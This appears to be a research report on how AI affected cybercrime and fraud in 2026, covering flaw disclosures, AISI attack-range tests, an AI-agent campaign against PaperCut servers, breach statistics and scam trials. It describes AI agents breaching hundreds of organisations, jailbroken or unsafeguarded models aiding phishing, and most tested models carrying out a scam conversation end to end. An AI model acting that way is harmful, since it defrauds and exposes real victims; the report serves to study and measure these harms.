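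In VulnCheck's data, the share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell, but not by enough to stop the number of exploited flaws from rising. Published flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while exploited flaws rose by 10%, from about 450 to 495. If the share had stayed the same, attackers would have exploited about 650.

More published flaws also don't mean that software has become more flawed. Most of these flaws were already in the code, where an attacker could have found them first. Publishing a flaw with a patch protects everyone who updates and exposes those who don't. Whether more disclosures make people safer overall depends largely on how quickly they install patches, which neither count measures.

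Project Glasswing itself can account for only a small share of the software flaws published in the year. The 442 credited to Anthropic by November were about 0.5% of the 93,450 total.

### Why attacks did not keep pace

British officials and reporters were watching for a jump in attacks to match the jump in disclosures. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a 22 September article about a warning from an NCSC official, reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported officials' warning that the change was accelerating, although experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

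These statements are compatible with Google's figures, since a 67% rise in exploited flaws is still smaller than a doubling of disclosures. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, also used the November occasion to warn of a possible "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months. Later that month, Google described an AI framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input, one of several such incidents that autumn (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

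One explanation for the low number of attacks in those months is that defenders were able to use AI to find flaws before attackers could. This clearly helped in some places, such as Firefox. Once Mozilla has repaired a flaw, an attacker with an equally good model can exploit it only against people who haven't updated. The head start was less useful in open-source software, where most of the reported flaws had no known patch by November. It was also incomplete. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws. Google has since identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop, and thinks it may have stopped a large attack.

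The head start also can't explain why attackers ignored so many published flaws, which anyone could read about even without Mythos. Something after discovery must have been limiting attackers, such as the time it takes to write reliable exploits, a shortage of worthwhile targets or a lack of interest.

There is fairly strong evidence that attackers have little interest in new flaws, because old weaknesses still work. According to the NCSC, even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that victims were slow to patch. When AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most of them also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. An attacker who can already enter more networks than they can profit from gains little from learning about more flaws.

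If this is the main explanation, it is less reassuring than it first appears. Horne was concerned that AI would let attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. They could break into far more organisations without using any new flaws, and the totals that VulnCheck and Google publish would barely change. Those totals are therefore a poor measure of whether AI is increasing the number of victims, though they are a good measure of whether attackers are using the flaws AI discovers.

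Specialists disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in future. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely because an attacking agent can easily tell when it has succeeded and loses little when it fails. A defensive agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and a mistake can shut down the system it is protecting, so a person has to approve each action. In its annual report, the NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them. Both could be right if attackers benefit sooner and defenders benefit more once they learn to automate safely.

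Late confirmation also accounts for some of the gap. About 39% of the flaws in VulnCheck's half-year total had shown evidence of exploitation within a month of publication, and 30% took more than a year, so any count of recent flaws that have been exploited is incomplete. But late confirmation can't explain why the number exploited in the first 31 days stayed near 200, because that figure covers flaws of the same age in each year. As of mid-2026, attackers were using a smaller share of new flaws soon after publication. It will not be clear until well into 2027 whether that held for the much larger number disclosed in July and August.

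## Attacks run by AI agents: a rise that came late in 2026

Up to mid-2026, AI had changed cybercrime less than its test results suggested it might, largely because offenders could already rent tools and break in through old weaknesses. But between late August and November, security firms and governments began reporting break-ins run by AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results without waiting for a person. A model had first carried out such an attack across a whole simulated company network in April, so 2026 offers an unusually good chance to measure the diffusion lag, which is the time between a capability appearing in tests and appearing in real attacks.

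| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the first model to complete an attack on a simulated, weakly defended company network |
| June | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI could transform cyber operations within months |
| 7 July | Britain's NCSC says AI already helps attackers with parts of their work |
| 31 August | AI agents attack organisations that use PaperCut software |
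| September | AI-assisted attacks begin to rise, by the NCSC's later account |
| 1–16 October | Japan's privacy regulator receives 830 breach reports |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves its hardest simulated network |
| 24 November | The NCSC announces the rise in attacks |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its results and the NCSC responds |

Officials had expected part of this. Martin mentions the June warning in his September article, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the NCSC's July statement that some of attackers' work that once took weeks now took minutes.

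As late as 3 November, officials had not seen attacks rise along with the number of disclosed flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The increase may have been small at first, or investigators may have needed two months to recognise it.

### What the simulated networks showed

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences and includes a route that AISI built in for models to find. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range.

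AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder range. Zero Energy represents a firm that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, writes that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, working with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

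| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 168 dollars |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | 429 dollars |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models came out between July and November 2026, so results went from complete failure to complete success within a few months. GPT-6.2 Astra had only 12 runs, so its true success rate could be as low as about 78% (at 95% confidence). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

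The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. Nobody was defending the network, so AISI can't say whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or done damage in a live one. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

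The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It told organisations to take whatever they could off the internet, patch the rest within hours, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

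The lack of defenders makes the result less relevant to a bank whose security team watches its network around the clock. This limitation matters less for schools and small firms where nobody is watching either. Many of the victims in the first large campaign were organisations like these.

### The PaperCut campaign

In late August 2026 the maker of PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage printing, confirmed that attackers were exploiting two flaws in it and released emergency patches. *Agents Gone Wild*, an analysis by GreyNoise, a security firm that runs sensors to attract and record attacks, describes how one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI from 31 August.

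The agents did most of the work on their own. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that they compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in under four hours, and at one point the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, and used OpenAI's Codex coding software and publicly available security tools.

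The agents were much less successful once they were inside. GreyNoise found that they took login details from 280 victims but gained full administrative control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organisations (3%). It could not tell whether the attacker planned to pass the access on to others, steal data or deploy ransomware. The campaign therefore adds substantially to a count of breaches but has not yet added to a count of losses.

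The number of victims wasn't unprecedented either, since the MOVEit attack, which predates such agents, had more than a thousand. The PaperCut attack stands out because it took so little time and human effort. The agents also hit organisations in Russia, China and other countries that the attacker had told them to avoid, which suggests that nobody was checking each target.

More than half of the victims, 204, were in education. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base and doesn't think the attacker targeted schools in particular.

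### Britain and the United States

The NCSC announced the wider rise on 24 November in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks involving what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages that let a model run an attack. Their developers originally built them for authorised security testing.

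*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents' tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. But the agent frameworks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

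The most common framework was Artex. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, but its warning didn't include the number of attacks. Attackers reportedly used Artex in October to compromise the European Commission.

The NCSC didn't publish the number of incidents either, so its "marked rise" could mean an increase from five to fifteen or from fifty to five hundred. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later use.

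### Japan's 830 reports

The largest published figures come from Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The commission released monthly figures in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access", 2026). The daily averages here are calculated from its totals.

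| 2026 | Reports | Average per day | Reports affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

At the average rate for April to June, the commission would have received about 90 reports in those 16 days of October. The number of very large incidents also increased, so the jump can't have come only from companies reporting trivial incidents.

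But one attack can produce several reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same event. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, and that such incidents are becoming more common. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one service provider that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If all of those companies filed reports, that single attack would generate more than two and a half times as many reports as the commission received in the first half of October.

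Other counts also show a rise, but a smaller one. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı* (2026), a Turkish news story, gives 193 reported incidents at Japanese companies in October, 138% more than in September. The commission's daily average rose about fivefold over the same period. A survey by the MM Research Institute found 237 breaches in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services to businesses. Until the summer, such providers had fewer than ten a month. These sources use different definitions, but together they suggest that attacks in Japan at least doubled in October and that a shift towards attacking shared providers multiplied the number of reports.

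The commission's total of 260 million people affected since April is inflated for a similar reason. That is about twice Japan's population, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) says it counts many people more than once. But the commission's figures leave out banks and telecoms companies, which report elsewhere.

Its table doesn't mention AI. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office has officially linked the attacks to AI, telling businesses on 5 November that attackers were quite likely using it to study and break into their targets (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い*, 2026). The office also found several cases in which basic protections had been inadequate (Umebayashi, *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起*, 2026), which fits the British finding about familiar weaknesses. But attackers everywhere could get the same AI tools, so the tools alone don't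 explain why the jump in Japan was so steep.

### How long was the lag, and what set it?

The rise began in September, about five months after AISI's result in April. Five months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for attacks run by agents, if the lag is measured to routine use rather than to the first recorded case, which came earlier.

Offenders may have spent most of those five months waiting for a model they could use without a developer's supervision. They couldn't use the model that passed the test in April, because Anthropic had restricted access to it. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, so an open-weight model of similar ability would have appeared between August and October, which is when the attacks increased. If so, offenders began using such a model within weeks of getting it.

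The fit is close, but it is based on one episode, so it is weak evidence. It isn't known whether the DeepSeek model behind the PaperCut campaign could have completed The Last Ones. The campaign may not have required that ability, since exploiting the same flaws on hundreds of servers is easier than working through a whole network, and the agents gained full control of very few of the servers.

The NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. It doesn't say which of these mattered most. Each may have been necessary, because a framework needs a model that can run it, most criminals can do little with a capable model until somebody packages it, and neither spreads far if it costs too much or the developer bans the user. If so, the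 timing of the rise depended on which of them became available last.

Raw capability at the frontier was probably not the last condition needed for the rise. The rise began before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and the attacks relied on old weaknesses and ordinary tools. If attackers had been waiting for a model that could do what no human could, the incidents should have involved new kinds of flaw or new techniques. The PaperCut flaws are a partial exception because they had been public for only a few days, but patches existed and human attackers had presumably already exploited them.

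Capability still mattered in a more modest sense. By the autumn, a cheap model could do what a person had always been able to do, which was run these tools one after another, and it could do so for as many targets as the attacker wanted. This is mainly volume uplift, which a trial that measured only success rates would miss.

Suppose an attempt costs 168 dollars, AISI's median for GPT-6.2 Astra, and succeeds 3% of the time, the share of PaperCut victims where the agents gained full control. Each success would then take about 33 attempts and cost 5,600 dollars. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different models and very different targets, but a ransomware gang could afford many attacks at that price. It might struggle to find people to carry out 33 attempts by hand for each success.

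The NCSC had expected packaging to be important. In an early assessment, it predicted that the "commoditisation" of AI tools, towards 2025 and beyond, would almost certainly make criminals as well as states more capable. It was right about the mechanism, though the marked rise came late in 2026. In a later forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to help skilled attackers find and use unknown flaws. It also warned that a large proportion of systems would become more vulnerable because they failed to keep up. The warning about vulnerable systems describes the autumn's attacks better than the prediction about unknown flaws.

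If the same pattern repeats, the skills that AISI measured on Zero Energy should reach open-weight models about four to six months after the November test, between March and May 2027. The NCSC says only that this is likely during 2027. Restricting one company's model would delay this less than it might seem, because several developers have built similar systems. A 2026 RUSI commentary made this point about Mythos, which it described as one of a class of capabilities likely to spread.

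Murray's May 2025 essay argued that slow adoption was unlikely to explain why the expected cybercrime had not appeared. The events of late 2026 don't show that he was wrong. He was writing about older skills, such as coding and drafting emails, nearly a year before any model completed AISI's simulated attack. The forum evidence also suggests that slow adoption doesn't explain the low misuse of those older skills. Criminals had no comparable ability to run attacks with agents until 2026. Adoption since then seems to have taken months, so the delay could explain why few such attacks were seen over a summer, but not over several years.

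### Are agents just easier to catch?

Attacks run by agents are noisy. The NCSC says this makes the current frameworks easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. The rise could therefore have looked larger than it was, because these attacks were easier to notice.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 break-ins a month by hand and investigators detect 20% of them, or 200. If the attackers switch to AI agents and make the same number of break-ins, but investigators now detect 60%, the number detected triples to 600. Nearly all 600 would also show signs of AI, so the figure for AI-assisted attacks would rise from almost zero to almost 600 even though the number of victims stayed the same.

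Some of this has probably happened, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation. GreyNoise identified 395 breached organisations in one campaign, and the attacker probably wouldn't have broken into all of them by hand. Organisations also report attacks to the NCSC partly because they notice consequences such as downtime, which they would notice whether a person or an agent was responsible. If a new framework made agents harder to detect, the published figures could fall while the number of victims rose.

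The main figures from the autumn differ a lot in how well they establish AI's role and what they reveal about harm:

| Figure | Evidence that AI was involved | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut: 395 organisations | Strong: GreyNoise studied the attacker's tools and infrastructure | Entry to all 395 and full control of 12, with no known losses |
| Britain: a "marked rise" | Fairly strong: the NCSC names the frameworks involved | Some downtime and some footholds, with no totals |
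| Japan: 830 reports in 16 days | Weak: officials consider AI use likely, without a finding for each case | Actual or suspected leaks, 22 affecting over a million people each |

The Japanese figures are the best evidence that total harm rose, but they have the weakest link to AI. They also count breaches by the date companies discovered and reported them, which may be some time after they happened. By mid-October the leaks were headline news, and companies that checked their systems could have found older breaches. That might explain part of October's jump, but probably not the increase that began in July.

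In the PaperCut campaign, by contrast, there is little doubt that AI agents did the work, but the harm is unclear because nobody knows what the attacker did with the access. An attacker who can enter 395 organisations in a few days still has to decide which are worth robbing and then get money out of them. Nothing in the campaign shows that agents have made either step easier.

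## Scams: modest test results and large losses

Scams differ from the PaperCut campaign in that the harm is clear but AI's role is not. In 2025, people reported $17.7 billion in online fraud losses to the FBI alone. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether chatbots help people plan scams and found that they mostly didn't.

### Asking chatbots how to commit fraud

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Institute's test. It covers romance scams, in which a fraudster courts someone online and then asks for money, identity theft, and the impersonation of chief executives to trick employees into transferring funds. The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning and choosing a target to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. They wrote an opening question and a follow-up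 for each stage, so a full test consisted of twelve questions in a row. They wrote separate versions for a lone amateur, a lone offender with technical skills and an organised group.

Police and policy officials who specialise in fraud checked that the scenarios were realistic and helped to write the marking scheme, which had two six-point scales. One measured whether an offender could use the answer directly, and the other whether the answer gathered information better than a web search would. On both scales, 1 meant a refusal, 2 meant generic material that a basic search would turn up, and 4 meant something like a ready-to-use message or detailed instructions. Experts scored a sample of answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose marks agreed fairly well with theirs, scored the rest.

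The team ran 20,088 evaluations on fourteen text models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and two open-weight models that others had retrained to remove their safeguards. Answers scored 1 or 2 for usability in 88.5% of cases and for information in 67.5%. Overall, 5.6% of answers scored 4 or more for usability, compared with 22.5% for the two models without safeguards. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models offer "relatively minimal uplift" unless the user makes extensive efforts to get around safeguards.

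A refusal gets the lowest score even if the model could have given useful help, so the scores don't measure the models' full capabilities. The most capable models tested had safeguards, and the two without safeguards were small. Newer and larger models didn't score higher, which makes sense if the scores mostly reflected how readily the models complied. The test is therefore good evidence of what an offender can get from an ordinary chatbot with little effort, but not of what a strong model would provide if it complied fully.

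The study by Mai and colleagues also had no comparison group, which they acknowledge. Experts estimated from experience, without testing, what a web search would have found, so the result is not an uplift ratio of the kind a randomised trial produces.

### Experiments on people

Other researchers have tested whether AI can deceive people, usually by sending fake phishing emails, which try to get the recipient to click on a harmful link. Fred Heiding and colleagues ran two influential early trials. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails by GPT-4 with emails that people had designed using a set of psychological principles. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a second trial, in which AI also researched each target and personalised the email. The journal version is *Evaluating Large Language Models'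 Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026).

In the largest test of personalised emails, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. They used only open-weight models and the results of a web search for each person's email address.

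In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to older volunteers in California. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes a romance scam experiment in which volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two strangers every day for a week. One stranger was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers didn't know this. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

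| Trial | People | Measure of success | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | Clicked a link | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues (personalised email) | 101 | Clicked a link | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues (personalised email) | 7,741 | Clicked a link | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | Clicked in at least one of up to three emails | 11% | Not tested |
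| Heiding and colleagues (phone calls) | 4,100 | Said they would or might comply | 16.5% | 24.1% and 32.6% in two scenarios |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 | Installed an app | 46% | 18% |

The first two trials suggest that AI caught up with human experts between 2023 and 2024. But the second had only about 25 people in each of its four groups, so it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. In the much larger university experiment, human-written personalised emails got more than twice as many clicks as AI-written ones. The AI-personalised emails still did better than generic ones, which got clicks from only 3.9% of recipients.

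The romance trial is the only one in which AI clearly did better than people, and it is very small. The percentages correspond to about ten volunteers for the AI and four for the human partners. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice. The AI and human partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. However, the volunteers reported more trust in the AI partner and sent it most of their messages, which makes it more plausible that the AI's conversation made a difference.

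The trial with older volunteers shows that AI-written emails can fool some people, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show that AI made the emails more dangerous. Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?* describes an experiment in which researchers posing as a fictitious government agency contacted 644 people with an average age of 85.6, and 16.4% fell for the deception completely. That is higher than the 11% in the AI trial, although the people, the approach and the definition of success were different.

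The trials suggest that current AI is roughly as persuasive as a competent person, and sometimes less so. None shows it making a skilled scammer several times more likely to succeed. Its clearest advantage is cost. Czybik and colleagues paid about three cents for each personalised email. At their click rates, an attacker with plenty of targets should prefer a human writer only if the writer costs less than about seven cents an email, which buys about a minute and a half of work at three dollars an hour. A human writer is still the better choice when the only target is someone who controls a company's bank account.

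### What people lose, and how much of it is labelled AI

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud made up 85% of the losses, and most of the rest came from other online crime such as data breaches.

The center also began labelling complaints as AI-related in 2025 and had not published a figure for them before, as PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* notes. The shares below are calculated from the center's totals.

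| Crime type | Losses, 2025 | Losses labelled AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 20.9 billion dollars | 893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 8.6 billion | 632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 3.0 billion | 30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 2.1 billion | 19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 929 million | 19 million | 2.0% |

Business email compromise includes the executive impersonation that the Institute tested. The British figures that Mai and colleagues cite are less complete. They put romance fraud at 106 million pounds a year and the average loss from executive impersonation at over 10,000 pounds, but they are not broken down by AI use.

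The 4.3% is almost certainly too low as a measure of how often scammers use AI. It depends on complaints that mention AI, and someone who has spent months writing to a fake lover usually has no way of knowing who or what wrote the replies. The FBI itself says that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. (Many victims also never report a scam at all, which affects the total as well as the share.)

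Interviews with people who had worked in scam operations suggest a much higher figure. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 of them, mostly trafficking survivors from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal groups run romance and investment scams. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT every day. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to compounds of this kind. That fraud cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, about a third of all reported losses. If those 34 people were typical, AI played some part in most of that $7.2 billion.

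As with coding on the criminal forums, though, wide use of AI doesn't necessarily lead to much more crime. The scam compounds were already stealing billions with human-written scripts, and a scammer who polishes a message with ChatGPT might well have got the money without it.

The trend in reported losses doesn't show how much AI added to them. Losses rose from 4.2 billion dollars in 2020 to 10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, before most people had used a chatbot. They then rose by about 27% a year, to 20.9 billion in 2025. Because growth slowed after ChatGPT's release, the totals give no sign that AI sped it up, but they don't rule it out either. The earlier figures include the pandemic, when much of life moved online, and growth might have slowed even more without AI.

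### What a test of information leaves out

The Institute mainly tested whether a model could give an offender useful information. The scammers Gressel and colleagues describe needed little of it, because their managers gave them detailed scripts, fake personas and weeks of training. They used ChatGPT to translate messages, make them sound more fluent or upper-class, and draft replies to victims' messages.

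Translation could matter a great deal without affecting the Institute's scores. Without it, a worker who speaks only Chinese can't run a romance scam in Spanish, so an uplift trial would measure an infinite ratio. Insiders said workers now wrote to victims in Arabic, Portuguese, French and other languages. Each new language gives a scammer millions more possible victims, even if each one is no easier to fool.

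The test also left out voices and images. The interviews suggest that compounds routinely use face-swapping software for short video calls, to reassure victims who want to see the person they are writing to. R Street, a US think tank, describes a woman who sent more than 81,000 dollars to a man who addressed her in a personal video, which her daughter recognised as a deepfake. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* warns that such media may provide different levels of uplift, and UK AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* sets out the Institute's plans to test them, along with AI agents.

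Voice cloning accounts for little of the recorded loss from scams so far. In the phone call study, the most effective scam used a cloned voice of the listener's sister in distress, and 36% of participants said they would or might comply. The FBI recorded just over $5 million in losses from this type of distress scam in 2025. The survey answers probably overstate how often people would comply in practice, because the sister was imaginary and people could call a real sister back. Criminals also need a recording of the right voice before they can clone it.

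A model can also carry out a scam itself instead of advising a scammer. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten recent models play a seller who offers free garden furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same models played the buyers. Eight of the ten played the seller in almost every conversation, and the buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). That rate does not indicate how often real people would pay, because the buyers were models with instructions that made most of them easy to persuade. But the experiment shows that many current models will carry out a simple scam conversation from start to finish. The Institute's test could not have detected this because it used a fixed list of questions.

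### Herley's argument about wasted time

The economics of scams help explain why reducing the time scammers spend on conversation could matter more than making them more persuasive. In *Why do Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why fraudsters kept using a story that so many people recognised as a scam. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the scammer then has to spend hours writing to everyone who replies, including people who will become suspicious and never pay. An absurd story puts those people off at the start, so the few who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

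The scammer's profit is

profit = (number who pay × average payment) − (number who reply × cost of each conversation)

In an invented example, a scammer can send a million people either a crude email or a convincing one, and each victim pays 1,000 dollars.

| | Crude email | Convincing email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 2,000 |
| People who pay | 20 | 60 |
| Profit if a conversation costs 50 dollars | 15,000 dollars | −40,000 dollars |
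| Profit if a conversation costs 1 dollar | 19,900 dollars | 58,000 dollars |

When people handle the conversations, at 50 dollars each, the convincing email triples the number of victims but loses money, because 1,940 of the 2,000 conversations bring in nothing. If AI handles them for a dollar each, the convincing email becomes much more profitable than the other one. The two emails are equally profitable at about 21 dollars a conversation. The scammer therefore switches to the convincing email, and the number of victims rises from 20 to 60.

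An uplift trial would miss this increase, because AI is no more persuasive here than the person it replaced.

Cheaper conversations also make smaller thefts profitable. If 3% of the people who reply eventually pay, a scammer needs an average payment of about 1,667 dollars to break even when each conversation costs 50 dollars, but only about 33 dollars when each costs one dollar. The seller's side cost less than half a cent per payment for four of the models that Squire tested. At half a cent a conversation, one 35-dollar fee would cover 7,000 conversations. A real scammer would also have to pay for accounts and listings, and replace them when the marketplace removed them, which might become the main expense.

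The interviews with insiders support Herley's account that scammers have limited time to spend on targets. Workers had to learn a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. If AI wrote the messages, a scam compound could keep writing to many of these people.

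If that were already happening on a large scale, we would expect many more victims and smaller average losses. The FBI's figures mostly show the opposite. Between 2020 and 2025, complaints rose by only 27%, from 791,790 to just over a million, while the average loss per complaint roughly quadrupled, from about 5,300 dollars to 20,699. However, people who lose 35 dollars seldom report it to the FBI, so these figures could easily miss a large increase in small scams.

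Cryptocurrency investment fraud is a partial exception. Complaints about it rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. Herley's argument predicts such a fall for the type of scam in which AI use seems most common. But this is only one year of data, and greater awareness of the fraud could also lower the average if it led people to stop paying sooner or to report smaller losses.

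Cheap conversation also weakens one defence against scammers. Volunteers known as scambaiters pretend to be victims to waste scammers' time, and researchers are now building AI agents to do the same and gather information. If each conversation costs a scammer 50 dollars, 10,000 fake victims would cost 500,000 dollars, but at one dollar per conversation they would cost only 10,000 dollars. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) predicts an arms race in which scammers use AI to tell baiters from real victims while defenders improve their agents to avoid detection.

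### AI against trafficked workers

If Herley is right, AI matters only if it costs less than the people who now do the work, many of whom are captives. In late 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to AI models.

Whether AI is cheaper than a human worker depends on how many victims each worker can handle. Gressel and colleagues report that workers manage dozens of conversations at once. If a worker costs the compound 300 dollars a month, an invented figure, and keeps up 30 conversations, each conversation costs 10 dollars a month. Squire's cheapest models cost less than half a cent for a scam that typically took three exchanges. At that rate, a romance scam with 50 messages a day would cost about 2.50 dollars a month. The true cost would probably be several times higher,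 because a model has to keep reprocessing the earlier conversation to stay consistent. Neither option is therefore obviously cheaper for long scams, but AI is clearly cheaper for short ones.

A scam compound can use both human workers and AI. If AI drafts the replies so that a worker can handle 90 conversations instead of 30, the labour cost per conversation falls from 10 dollars to 3.33 dollars. Insiders described small trials of this arrangement. AI also has an advantage unrelated to the cost of messages, since police can raid a building full of captives much more easily than they can find a program running on rented computers.

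The result for phone scams is different because Heiding and colleagues compared AI with callers paid US wages. Their summary of the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, estimates that a human caller would lose $27 an hour, while the best AI systems would make $1 to $3. Building the system would cost about $16,000, which would take 226 to 655 days of continuous calling to earn back. The profit is small even on these assumptions, and a gang that pays its callers far less than US wages has much less reason to switch to AI.

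Gressel and colleagues mapped a compound division of about 300 people, in which 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust. The other 13% included managers, technical staff, money launderers and the senior scammers who persuade victims to invest. If AI took over all the early conversations and the group retrained the displaced staff for the remaining jobs, it could handle at most about 7.7 times as many victims (1/0.13). Without retraining, it would save on labour but could take on more victims only until its senior scammers ran out of time. Insiders consistently described their part of the work as too important to leave to AI.

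## Getting paid: ransoms, money mules and laundering

Other online criminals who are after money may also find victims faster than they can profit from them, as the scam compounds do. If so, an AI system that helps them break into accounts and networks could do well in tests but add little to their income. Hughes and colleagues include cashing out in the routine work that criminals must automate before they can expand.

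Three studies that predate generative AI provide much of the older evidence for this claim. They support different versions of it, because a criminal can struggle to find anyone who will pay, to collect the payment, or to spend the money safely.

### 350 million emails and 28 customers

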